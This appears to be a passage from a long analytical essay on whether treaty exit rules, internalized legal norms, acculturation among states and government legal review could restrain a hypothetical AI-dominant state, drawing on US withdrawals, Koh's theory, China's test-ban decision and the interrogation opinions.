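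Few modern states have had as little to fear from foreign punishment as the United States had in 2001. But it did not revive the Reagan administration's reading of the ABM Treaty or start building missile defenses in violation of it. In October 2001 the Pentagon even postponed tests that might have broken the treaty, which the United States was about to leave. Internalization seems to have governed how the United States withdrew, but it did not prevent the withdrawal.

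### Leaving lawfully

The inequality in the first section compared the gain from a breach with the losses it would bring. A state that can leave a treaty may lose much more or much less at home by leaving than by violating it. Suppose that a government faces no external losses either way, and that at home it would lose 5 by violating the treaty and 2 by leaving. If freedom from the treaty is worth 4, the government will not violate it but will leave. Even a stronger aversion to breaking the law among its officials would not keep it in the treaty, because it could still leave at a loss of only 2.

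American practice since 2001 suggests that the cheaper route is usually exit.

| Commitment | Rule on leaving | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | six months' notice | gave notice in December 2001, left in June 2002 |
| Paris climate agreement | no notice in the first three years, then one year's notice | announced its exit in June 2017, gave notice in November 2019, left in November 2020 |
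| Intermediate-range missile treaty | six months' notice | gave notice in February 2019, left in August 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | no withdrawal clause | reimposed sanctions in 2018 |
| World Health Organization | one year's notice, with dues paid | gave notice in January 2025, left in January 2026 with dues unpaid |

The first American exit from the Paris agreement is the most striking case. The Trump administration could have ignored the withdrawal timetable at almost no risk, yet it waited more than three years. But waiting did little to constrain it, because each country sets its own emissions target under the agreement, and the administration had stopped pursuing the American one as soon as it announced that it was leaving.

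The United States set its own conditions for leaving the World Health Organization. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations for the current year. The administration observed the notice period, which was easy, but left with about $260 million unpaid. The Iran deal, by contrast, had no exit procedure, and the United States stopped honouring it.

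A powerful state can also use the threat of a lawful exit to get better terms. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates postal services charge each other. In 2019 the other members agreed to let the United States set its own rates for incoming parcels, and it stayed. An AI-dominant state could use the same threat to get better terms in almost any treaty that others valued more than it did.

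The American constitution makes treaties much easier to leave than to join. Joining one needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but the text doesn't mention withdrawal, and presidents have claimed that power for themselves. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, complains that in his first term Donald Trump claimed he could end major agreements at will "without paying so much as lip service" to consulting Congress. Congress can make withdrawal harder, as it did in December 2023 with a law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A president who thinks the law unconstitutional would have to fight Congress over it, and probably go to court, which makes leaving more difficult domestically even if he eventually wins.

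The ordinary six-month exit clause therefore offers very little protection in an AI agreement with a state that may become dominant. A longer notice period would give that state's own legislators, courts and voters time to object, and a statute like the one on NATO would give them legal grounds. The extra time would not help other countries much directly, since by assumption they could not use it to hurt the departing state.

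### How Koh's examples have lasted

Koh's theory has an obvious psychological gap. He says that judges, officials and politicians grow accustomed to following international law and keep following it even when a violation would serve the state better, but he doesn't really explain how they acquire such a strong habit. His answer is mostly about organisations. Legal advisers get a mandate to check policy against international rules, and agencies adopt standard procedures that follow them. Because the rules are connected, breaking one causes trouble with others. The Haitian boat shows that this can happen, but not that the procedures would survive a direct order from a president who knew about them and wanted something else.

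Robert Keohane objected in 1998 that the theory relies on selected successes. Koh concedes that the process "works sporadically" and that its failures, in Cambodia, Bosnia and Rwanda, are often the easiest part to see. He defends studying successes by comparing it to medicine, where doctors learned how prevention works from early successes against polio. That is a fair reason to look closely at cases that went well, but studying them cannot show how often a rule takes hold or whether something else produced the good result.

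The later history of the cases Koh chose in the 1990s is a better test of his theory, because he could not select for it. The United States left the ABM Treaty and did not sign the landmine treaty by the 2006 deadline. Koh had already lost the Haitian refugee case in the Supreme Court, which held that the government could return people it stopped on the high seas. The government changed its Haitian policy in 1994 after international criticism and pressure from black members of Congress, but by Koh's account its stated policy was still problematic several years later.

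Torture is the hardest case for Koh because the United States had gone so far in internalizing the ban on it. By the mid-1990s the ban was in a ratified treaty, a federal statute and a line of court decisions, and few Americans would have defended torture in public. The Bush administration still authorised it after the attacks of September 2001. The ban did have some force later. Congress explicitly prohibited cruel treatment of prisoners in American custody, and in January 2006 Bush said he did not think a president could order torture. Koh wrote that year that it was still disputed whether the government had really given up torture.

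So a thoroughly internalized rule failed when leaders thought the stakes were high, then helped bring policy partly back into compliance over several years. A state without such a rule might never have changed course. But slow correction is much less reassuring when an act can't be undone. If an AI-dominant state disabled another country's armed forces or seized its territory, a correction four or five years later would come too late.

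Koh's foreign examples lasted better. Britain incorporated the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law in 1998, as he expected, and South Africa has kept its constitution. This fits an observation by Gregory Shaffer, another scholar of transnational law, that the process mostly describes law entering weaker states. South Africa had changed course under sanctions. Britain was hardly weak, but it belonged to a system with a European court that ruled against it when it breached the Convention. Half a dozen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the ones that went worst were those in which outsiders had the least power over the state.

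Domestic institutions also choose among international rules, and tend to choose those that suit their existing values. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down European measures that carried out UN Security Council sanctions, because the people affected had been unable to defend themselves. Many lawyers would applaud that decision, but it means that internalization partly filters international rules, and a state with no reason to care about foreign opinion could filter out as many as it liked.

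### The Trump administrations

Koh addresses the case of a powerful state with a hostile leader most directly in his 2018 book, *The Trump Administration and International Law*. He argued that international law had constrained American foreign policy even under Trump, because internalized rules create default patterns of behaviour that are hard to change without sustained effort. According to a review by Hakimi, an American international lawyer, Koh also argued that Trump would achieve more by using international law than by dismissing it. She calls Koh's claims for the law's effectiveness "overdrawn or unsubstantiated", though she does not think they are wrong. She would rather defend international law as a shared way of arguing across borders about how governments use their power, and she thought that practice was deteriorating under Trump.

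Trump's first-term record can be read in Koh's favour. Trump threatened to leave NATO, the World Trade Organization, the North American trade agreement and the trade agreement with South Korea, but stayed in all four, though he renegotiated the two trade agreements. He announced withdrawals from agreements and bodies including the Paris agreement, the UN Human Rights Council, UNESCO, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Iran deal.

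The commitments that survived are mostly those whose loss would have hurt the United States, whereas Koh's theory would predict the ones most deeply embedded in American law and values. Trading partners could have raised tariffs on American exports, and leaving NATO would have put military bases and alliances at risk. Nobody could do much to the United States for leaving UNESCO. Trade agreements are also well embedded in domestic law, so the two explanations overlap, but the pattern is about what one would expect if external consequences were the main reason the United States kept its commitments.

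After Trump lost the 2020 election, President Biden quickly returned to commitments including the Paris agreement, the World Health Organization and the Human Rights Council, as Posner notes in *Applying Harold Koh's Transnational Legal Model to Current Human Rights Challenges*. Posner, who like Koh had been a senior human rights official in the State Department, quotes Koh's view that internalized norms become habits that are "surprisingly hard to break". But on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization. A year later he ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

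If a country joins, leaves, rejoins and leaves again as the presidency changes hands, only one party has internalized the commitment, not the country's leaders as a group. That could still restrain an AI-dominant state while that party held office, but other countries could not rely on it beyond one electoral term.

Posner's example is Hong Kong, whose people, he thinks, had a deep-seated habit of obeying the law. He used this habit to explain why Beijing was finding it so hard to impose its authority. The example also shows that a government must have the habit itself to be restrained by it. Hong Kong's judges, journalists and citizens had the habit, but the government that was arresting activists and lawyers did not, and tens of thousands of residents were already leaving when Posner wrote in 2021.

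By 2025 Koh sounded much less confident about the United States. His essay describes how presidents of both parties gained power over foreign affairs while Congress went along and the courts mostly deferred. Executive branch lawyers helped, usually in good faith, by writing opinions that expanded the president's authority to respond to threats. Koh writes that they could always assume a president would have "some internalized limit", a sense of duty or shame that would hold him back. Trump, he says, displayed no such limit. Since returning to office, Trump has also put heavy pressure on government lawyers, which weakens the offices Koh's theory relies on.

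The essay describes almost the same mechanism as the theory, but with the opposite result. In the theory, officials interpret a rule and others repeat the interpretation until it becomes a habit that is hard to break. The essay describes officials interpreting the president's powers broadly, and their successors building on that interpretation until unilateral action seems normal. The process does not guarantee that the habit will favour international law. Over several decades as the strongest power, the United States seems to have acquired habits of both following international law and acting unilaterally, and when they conflicted it often acted unilaterally.

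Koh has not given up on domestic resistance. He counts more than a hundred rulings, by judges whom presidents of both parties had appointed, that blocked early initiatives of Trump's second term. He hopes that public opinion, Congress, the courts and America's allies can together reverse the trend, but an AI-dominant state would not have to worry about the allies.

### The ICC judges' suit

A case now in a New York court illustrates much of the theory. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States helped negotiate its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, and President Clinton signed it in 2000, but the country never joined. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges in retaliation for an arrest warrant against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu,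 and an earlier decision to open a case on alleged war crimes by American troops in Afghanistan. Psaledakis (2026), in *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*, reports that three of the judges, from Canada, Uganda and Benin, sued in Manhattan on 24 June 2026. They argue that the sanctions are unlawful and that the administration designed them to punish and coerce judges.

A week later Koh joined the case as an unpaid expert witness. In *Expert Declaration of Harold Hongju Koh in Support of Plaintiffs*, Koh (2026) argues that the sanctions violate American duties to cooperate with the UN, to respect the immunities of international organisations, to let other states punish international crimes and to respect the independence of judges. He also relies on Clinton's signature, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, even before ratifying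 it.

That last argument is vulnerable because the duty ends once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the Bush administration did in 2002. Koh replies that the signature still stands and that he repudiated the "unsigning" in 2010, speaking for the Obama administration as its legal adviser. But the present administration has also made clear that it does not intend to join.

Koh's argument from domestic law is stronger. In 2002 Congress passed a statute to protect American and allied personnel from the International Criminal Court (ICC). If the ICC pursues any of them, the president may provide lawyers, send the court evidence of innocence and appear before it. If it detains them, he may use all necessary means to free them, except bribes or other inducements. Koh calls the statute a shield and not a sword, because nothing in it allows the president to punish judges. The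 administration has relied instead on a declaration of national emergency. It can also point to Congress's statement in the same statute that the United States would not recognise the court's jurisdiction over Americans.

The history of that statute illustrates selective internalization. From the start, it allowed the government to help bring foreign war criminals to justice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Senate unanimously encouraged other countries to take Russian crimes to the ICC, Congress widened the permission to assist, and Biden had the military and intelligence agencies share evidence with the court. Russia, like the United States, is not a member of the ICC. American law had accepted the court's authority over foreigners while rejecting it for Americans, a form of internalization that a dominant state would probably prefer.

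The suit did not deter the administration. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the ICC as an institution, blocking any assets it had in the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." and that he expected America's allies to join in (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). This goes well beyond lawfully leaving a treaty. The United States was not a member of the court, and it used its economic power to try to stop other countries from running a court they had created.

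American organisations have had some success in resisting. Judge Jesse Furman, who also has the judges' case, issued an order protecting two US-based groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*, reports that a federal judge had made such protection permanent by late November 2026.

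This is real internal restraint, achieved without threats from any foreign government. But it protects only the people American courts are willing to protect, and the victories reported so far were won by groups inside the country. The foreign judges are asking for broader protection, because they were sanctioned for work they did in The Hague under a treaty the United States never ratified. The October sanctions give American companies and individuals until April 2027 to end their business with the court in The Hague.

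## Acculturation: keeping rules because other states do

Governments also adopt rules with much less argument than Koh describes, because the countries they compare themselves with already have. Goodman and Jinks (2004) call this acculturation in *How to Influence States*. They asked how human rights treaties could change governments that nobody was willing to punish, a question that applies quite directly to an AI-dominant state.

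### Payoffs, beliefs and belonging

Suppose a country still executes people for crimes they committed before they were 18, and its government decides to stop. Under coercion, it stops because a trading partner has made this a condition of a trade deal. The ministers' views on the death penalty haven't changed, but continuing these executions would lose them the deal. Coercion here includes rewards as well as threats, and by their 2013 book, which Balcerzak reviewed, Goodman and Jinks were calling it material inducement.

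If the ministers are persuaded, they come to believe that teenagers are too immature to deserve execution. Under acculturation, they may never decide whether that is true, but they notice that almost no country they respect still executes juvenile offenders, and they don't want theirs to be the exception.

Some of the pressure to conform is social. Other governments shame states that deviate by publicly condemning them, and praise states that conform, which scholars call back-patting. *Status as a Reward* (Johnstone, 2021) gives three reasons, drawn from the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, why a state might want the status that praise brings. Status may lead to material rewards such as aid. It may improve the state's reputation, and with it the terms of future bargains. Or leaders may value it for its own sake, because they like others to think well of them and their country.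 An AI-dominant state could do without the aid and the bargains, but its leaders might still enjoy the praise.

Officials can feel cognitive pressure even when nobody else reacts to what their state does. Officials designing a new law or ministry often copy what other countries have without checking whether it suits their own, which is called mimicry. They may also feel uncomfortable when their country does something that they believe a modern state does not do. Goodman and Jinks call shared models of statehood "global scripts", and an official who has fully absorbed one does not think of it as a foreign rule.

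In *International Law and State Socialization*, a later reply to critics, Goodman and Jinks (2005) explain that they do not mean that officials conform without thinking. People count disapproval and discomfort as disadvantages, though they seldom calculate them precisely. They do not consider whether the rule is a good one or what they would materially gain or lose by following it. Acculturation is therefore very close to an ordinary concern for reputation. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an official would still mind the disapproval if it could never lead to any loss of trade, aid or cooperation.

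| Mechanism | What changes | Why the executions stop | Once nobody can punish the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | the payoffs | a trading partner demands it | the reason disappears |
| Persuasion | beliefs about the rule | ministers think the practice is wrong | the reason lasts while they believe it |
| Acculturation through social pressure | the state's standing in a group | ministers dislike the group's disapproval | the reason lasts while they care about the group |
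| Acculturation through an absorbed script | the sense of what is normal | ministers no longer consider the practice | the reason lasts until something makes them consider it |

Goodman and Jinks expect a reference group to have more influence on a state when the group matters more to the state, is larger and has more contact with it. A country that hopes to join the European Union (EU) is a good example. Its leaders badly want to belong, more than two dozen members already follow the rules, and its officials spend years in meetings with officials from those members. Johnstone suggests that such a country may at first want membership for the economic benefits and later come to value it for its own sake.

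### Evidence that states copy one another

Votes for women are one of Goodman and Jinks's examples. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and a century later almost every country that held elections did so. In a 1997 study, the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan examined when 133 countries made the change between 1890 and 1990. They found that in the early decades a country's own politics mattered a good deal, including whether it had an organised suffrage movement. Later, international links and influences mattered more and domestic conditions less. Many states that became independent after 1945 gave men and women the vote at the same time, without the decades of campaigning it had taken in Britain or the United States.

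Martha Finnemore's 1993 study of government science offices shows that countries copied something they did not need. About 14 countries had an office to coordinate national science policy in 1955, and about 90 had one by 1975. If governments had been responding to a practical need, those with the most scientists should have acted first. Finnemore found little sign of this, and some countries set up an office when they had hardly any scientists to coordinate. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, had been teaching governments that a modern state should have one.

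Acculturation is difficult to prove because coercion and persuasion can lead to the same behaviour. Goodman and Jinks therefore look for governments that adopt a rule on paper and ignore it in practice, a pattern they call acculturation's "footprint". If ministers believed in the rule, they would presumably have applied it. But the footprint rules out persuasion much better than it rules out coercion, since a poor country that signs a human rights treaty to please its donors will also do as little as they allow. The suffrage study is better evidence against coercion, because few governments were threatening others over votes for women.

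These studies show that states copy one another's institutions. They provide less evidence about whether a state would copy others when that meant giving up an advantage over other countries, because a science office costs little and letting women vote does not weaken a country abroad.

### Form without conduct

Decoupling is the gap between the rules a state formally adopts and what it does. Many governments ratify human rights treaties and write rights into their constitutions but go on treating prisoners as before. Critics conclude that a treaty system built on acculturation would produce only shallow reforms, and that human rights law lacks enforcement.

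Goodman and Jinks reply that a hollow commitment can gain substance later. Once a government has ratified a treaty, local campaigners can cite it in court and in public, whatever the government intended. The commitment may also change the politicians who made it, through what the philosopher Jon Elster called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". People expect a politician to live up to what he has praised in public, and he may come to believe his own words because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and believe another. When other governments see that a signature proves little, they save their approval for states that pass laws, and later for states whose prisons improve. Goodman and Jinks (2008), in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, maintain that acculturation generally does not impede deeper reform and will often help it.

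The evidence for acculturation is mixed. Goodman and Jinks cite, with some reservations about its methods, a 2005 study of government repression from 1976 to 1999 by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. Where repression eased, they credited the growing legitimacy of human rights and the international civil society that promoted them.

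In an AI-dominant state, campaigners could still use a ratified treaty, and voters could still hold politicians to what they had said. But other governments can demand more in return for their approval only if the state still wants it. Governments can also satisfy social pressure with token measures. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, describes states that disagreed about whether to create an institution but, under strong pressure to do so, knowingly agreed on one that was badly designed for its stated purpose. An AI-dominant state could respond to calls for AI inspections similarly, by accepting inspectors who have no right to enter its largest data centres.

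### The people behind the state

Alvarez (2005), in *Do States Socialize?*, called acculturation "pop psychology without people". A state has no feelings, so someone inside it has to feel the pressure and act on it. He tested the theory on Britain's slow acceptance of the Genocide Convention, using a history that the legal historian Brian Simpson had reconstructed from government archives.

In 1948 many British officials thought the draft Genocide Convention would be useless against genocidal regimes and a nuisance for law-abiding ones. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that unless Britain voted for it, the country would end up in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour but did not join until 1970. The Home Office feared that foreign governments would use the convention to demand the extradition of their political enemies.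 It was willing to join with a reservation on asylum, but the Foreign Office considered such reservations wrong in principle.

Alvarez thinks acculturation leaves out much of what happened. The officials argued constantly about costs and benefits, and he doubts that any of them would have described their work as copying other states. Rivalry between departments also mattered, as did individuals, including a member of Parliament who kept pressing the issue. The mechanism is not much use to policymakers if it takes more than twenty years to work on a law-abiding democracy. Joining the convention also changed little. When Alvarez wrote, Britain had received only one extradition request under it, for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and the genocide charges failed.

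Goodman and Jinks accept that only people can be socialized, and that their theory needs case studies to show which people and how. Johnstone lists the possibilities they suggest: leaders may absorb the norm themselves, interest groups may absorb it and lobby the leaders, or the wider public may absorb it and push the government to follow. Goodman and Jinks point out that Britain had already accepted that genocide was wrong, and that its officials worried mainly about its place in the world. They also think slowness has an advantage, because habits that take a long time to form tend to last. They did not think another twenty to forty years was an unreasonable time to build a durable human rights culture.

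The files fit both readings, because the officials were weighing prestige, sometimes with a rival in mind. In 1952, when 38 states had already accepted the convention, the two departments jointly warned that staying out would give the Communists useful propaganda. A state with no serious rivals would have much less reason to worry about such propaganda.

### China and the nuclear test ban

A human rights treaty seldom reduces a government's military strength. Johnston's 2008 book *Social States* examines the harder subject of arms control. He studied China's diplomats in four international security forums between 1980 and 2000, looking for signs of mimicking, social influence and persuasion. The most useful case for judging a dominant state is the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996.

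China had military reasons to stay out of a test ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Powers Lead in Signing Atomic Test Ban*, China had carried out 45 tests, compared with 715 by Russia and 1,030 by the United States, and had the fewest warheads of the five declared nuclear powers. A ban would preserve the American and Russian lead in test data. Johnson (2013) notes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* that China kept testing once or twice a year during the talks.

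China then gave up its demand that the treaty allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, on condition that members could review the question after ten years. It accepted on-site inspections, although it feared that other countries would abuse them. It held a last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium, and signed the treaty in September on the first day it could. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called this a watershed in China's arms control policy.

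Johnston attributes the decision largely to social influence. If China had refused, it would have stood alone among the five nuclear powers and taken the blame for wrecking a treaty that most developing countries wanted. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford research centre's summary that is very sympathetic to Beijing, also lists a wish to keep up with the trend of the modern world among China's motives.

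*Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012) recounts that Johnston looked for bribes and threats that might explain China's cooperation better. Other states had offered rewards in some cases, but Johnston did not think these were what mattered. An opinion column in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), mentions a theory that China signed the nuclear test ban treaty because Japan had partly suspended its aid. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Japan had frozen most of its grants in 1995 but not its much larger loans, and China carried out two more tests after the freeze. The columnist suspected that China expected a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests, but could not say what the breakthrough was.

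The possibility that China gave up little by signing the treaty is harder to rule out. Arnett observes that new delivery systems had become more important than new warheads, and according to the Stanford summary, China already had an effective force for self-defence. China had also insisted that the treaty not enter into force until every country able to test had joined. The final text required 44 named states to ratify, and India was refusing even to sign. So China had good reason to think the treaty might never enter into force when it signed, and it still has not ratified it. The moratorium was a real concession, but China could have reversed it fairly easily.

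China also had wider material interests in good relations. According to the Stanford summary, Beijing wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy, which gave it a reason to avoid angering other countries even if none had made a specific threat. Johnston's main evidence against such explanations comes from anonymous interviews with officials in China, the United States and Canada between 1996 and 2001. Chinese diplomats had some reason to tell a foreign scholar that their country cared about its responsibilities, and few outsiders could check.

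Johnston discusses cases that count against his argument, including China's refusal to sign the 1997 landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and India had not signed it either, so China could refuse without standing alone among the major powers. China may also just have wanted to keep its mines. A statistical analysis summarised in Peace Science Digest supports this simpler explanation. It found that concern for reputation at home or abroad had no significant effect on whether states signed the treaty, but states that had used mines before were significantly less likely to sign.

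Johnston makes a good case that social pressure can influence a major power on a military question when the sacrifice is bearable. But China in 1996 was much weaker than the United States and hoped to rise within an order that others had built. His findings are therefore weaker evidence about a state that is already more powerful than all others.

### Whose opinion would matter

Courtney Fung, whose work Johnstone cites, argues that China sees itself as both a great power and a leading member of the Global South, and seeks approval from both groups. An AI-dominant state would have no equals to compare itself with. It might choose its old allies as a reference group, or the other democracies, or a few governments that admired it. It could also drop any members that criticised it, and the group would then do little to restrain it.

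The United States is the only UN member that has not joined the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which it signed in 1995 but never ratified. No reference group could be larger, yet the pressure to conform has not been enough to bring ratification. Goodman and Jinks note that powerful states often adopt human rights rules late, and they take this as a sign that weak states can influence strong ones. Late adoption could equally mean that strong states are less affected by the pressure to conform.

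Foreign practice does sometimes influence American law, though. In 2005 the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the United States was the only country that still officially allowed this punishment, and cited world opinion as confirming the Court's conclusion. It's a rare example of a reference group affecting the most powerful state without any serious threat of punishment. But the Court based its ruling on American law and practice, and 30 of the 50 states had already banned such executions, so foreign opinion seems to have supported a change that was well advanced at home.

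Leaders who no longer feared punishment could still want status. AI dominance might even make sincere admiration more attractive to them, since it is one of the few things a dominant state could not take by force. But praise from governments that are afraid to criticise has little value, and leaders who hear only that kind of praise may stop distinguishing it from sincere admiration.

The inequality in the first section assumed that *s*, the penalty from retaliation and a damaged reputation, falls to zero under complete dominance. If leaders still mind foreign contempt, *s* would stay slightly above zero, say at 1. Added to an internal penalty of 3, it would deter breaches worth up to 4, but not the breach worth 7. Foreign contempt is still an external sanction, even without tariffs or missiles. It would disappear if other governments became too frightened to object, and it would have no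 effect on a new president who didn't care what they thought.

Absorbed scripts are different because officials follow them even without an audience. Officials in an AI-dominant state would probably go on exchanging ambassadors and drafting treaties in the usual form because it would not occur to them to do otherwise. These habits count among the state's internal restraints. But the scripts that researchers have documented mostly concern how to organise a modern state, and they offer little guidance on what to do with overwhelming power over other countries. The nearest model officials could copy is the great power, and great powers have often invaded their neighbours and claimed spheres of influence.

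States also have no established script to follow for military AI or for opening AI development to inspectors. Votes for women took about a century to spread. Unless norms on AI spread much faster, a state could become dominant before its officials had absorbed any.

### When others copy the leader

Other countries might copy the dominant state's breaches, though the evidence from American withdrawals is mixed. No other country followed the United States when it announced its exit from the Paris climate agreement in 2017. But in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, Argentina announced that it would leave too.

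A simple model, based on work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows why such reactions are hard to predict. In the model, ten states all keep a rule, and one of them is AI-dominant. Among the other nine, the least committed keeps the rule only if all nine other states do, the next only if at least eight others do, and so on to the most committed, which needs just one other. If the dominant state breaks the rule, the least committed state sees only eight others keeping it and gives up. The next state then sees only seven and gives up too, and this continues until no state keeps the rule. But if the least committed state needs eight others instead of nine, it keeps the rule, so the rest do too, and the dominant state is the only violator.

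Real states care more about some countries than others, and the example of an AI-dominant state would probably count for more than one vote in ten. But a group of states can keep following a rule without the strongest ones. Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* studies treaties that other countries created without the United States, often against its opposition, and argues that they can still have considerable social force. One example is the landmine treaty, which the United States never joined but partly followed.

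If other states kept a rule, the dominant state's officials would keep meeting foreign colleagues who took it for granted, and some of those officials might eventually do the same. This depends on the state still sending them to the meetings. When the Trump administration ordered a mass withdrawal from international organisations, it also gave up many of the meetings where American officials would have felt pressure to conform.

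## Government lawyers and legal routine as a brake

Governments also employ lawyers to tell them when a plan is illegal. The US Defense Department alone has thousands, and a president who wants to use force usually hears from several of them, and from lawyers in other departments, before the military acts. Bureaucratic legalism is the routine by which such lawyers review, change or block decisions on legal grounds. Foreign governments have no part in this routine, so in principle it should work just as well in a state they cannot punish.

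### How lawyers review a military strike

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. President Trump said they belonged to the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and were carrying drugs. Two former government lawyers explain in Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight* how the government normally reviews such an operation.

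The president asks the regional military command, in this case Southern Command, for a plan setting out the operation's aim and the forces it would use. The legal adviser to the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the White House, then brings together senior lawyers from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. Some version of this group has existed since the Kennedy administration.

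The lawyers have to decide whether American law lets the president act, either because Congress has authorised force or because the Constitution gives him enough power of his own. They also have to decide whether international law allows the operation. A state that claims self-defence must be facing an armed attack, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. If there is an armed conflict, the laws of war determine whom its forces may attack and how.

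Maurer (2025), a retired army lawyer, argues in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* that the administration invoked the laws of war without first showing that there was a war. It initially defended the boat strike as complying with those laws, but they allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters on sight only in a war. Maurer does not think that drug smuggling is an armed attack that could justify a war, and without one, the people on the boat were criminal suspects.

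| Who gives advice | Main question | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department legal adviser | Does international law allow the operation? | object, or propose a narrower operation that is easier to justify | the secretary of state or the president |
| Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), in the Justice Department | Does American law allow it? | issue an opinion that other agencies treat as final | the attorney general or the president |
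| Pentagon general counsel | Is the plan lawful as a whole? | hold up or change a plan inside the department | the secretary of defense or the president |
| Military lawyers in the commands | Do the orders and targets comply with the laws of war? | get a target dropped or a rule of engagement changed | the commander |

None of these lawyers can veto a president's decision, and a president can choose among them when they disagree. In 2011 President Obama wanted to continue the air war in Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows without Congress's approval. The head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel thought he needed that approval. Obama sided with the White House counsel and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who thought the bombing did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution.

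Officials heed legal advice mainly because they might face legal consequences later. An official who relies on a written opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel is very unlikely to be prosecuted, so agencies like to get one before they do anything risky. A commander who ignores his lawyer has no such protection, and the lawyer may become a witness against him.

### Why leaders accepted it

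In Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, Jack Goldsmith traces the Pentagon's respect for lawyers to the Vietnam War. Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor who headed the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004. After the atrocities and breakdown of discipline in Vietnam, the military set up a law of war programme in 1974 and gave lawyers a larger role in operations to restore its honour and morale. These changes became more useful once live television could spread news of an abuse around the world at once.

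Some critics complained that lawyers had hampered NATO's operations in Kosovo. In later wars, commanders who wanted to win over the local population adopted rules of engagement far stricter than the laws of war required. These rules put their own troops at greater risk, and some people blamed the lawyers who had helped write them. But the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had badly damaged the American war effort, and Goldsmith describes a broad consensus that lawyers made the military more effective on balance. General Mark Martins, a military lawyer, also gave him a moral reason for involving lawyers, saying that the rule of law "legitimates violent conduct that otherwise would be both criminal and dishonorable".

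The Constitution gives a president final authority within the executive branch over what the law means, but presidents have nearly always delegated legal interpretation to the attorney general and other lawyers, who sometimes told them no. According to Goldsmith, presidents accepted this because ignoring the law tends to produce bad policy and political or legal trouble.

Michael Scharf and Paul Williams examined the same relationship from the State Department's side in *Shaping Foreign Policy in Times of Crisis* (2010). They brought together all ten living former legal advisers, who had served presidents from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush, and asked what part international law had played in the crises they handled. The advisers generally thought it had mattered. Their testimony is valuable because few other people were present. But they were judging their own influence, and saying that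 nobody had listened would have meant calling years of their own work useless. They also could not know much about decisions that leaders kept from them. Cases in which lawyers objected to something a president wanted, and the record shows what the government did next, are more informative.

### The interrogation opinions

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA wanted to know how harshly it could question prisoners without breaking the federal law against torture. In August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the law might not bind interrogators acting on the president's orders as commander in chief. It also discussed the defences interrogators could raise at trial.

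Similar methods soon reached the military. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved stress positions and using dogs to frighten prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, protested and threatened to put his objections in writing. Rumsfeld withdrew the approval in January 2003 and set up a working group. OLC then gave the group an opinion much like the one it had written for the CIA, and Pentagon leaders told the group to follow it.

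The top military lawyers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps all objected in writing. They warned that some of the methods were crimes under American military law and that interrogators might face prosecution. They also worried about foreign courts and about how enemies would treat captured Americans. Their objections did not change the opinion, although Rumsfeld approved a shorter list of methods that April.

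But the objectors kept their posts, and their argument outlasted the opinions. After Goldsmith took over OLC, he told the Pentagon in December 2003 to stop relying on the opinion it had received, and he withdrew the other in June 2004, after the Abu Ghraib photographs had become public. Congress barred Pentagon officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice, and later raised the services' top lawyers from two stars to three, as Just Security recounts. In July 2005 Senator Lindsey Graham, a reserve military lawyer, made the objectors' memos public.

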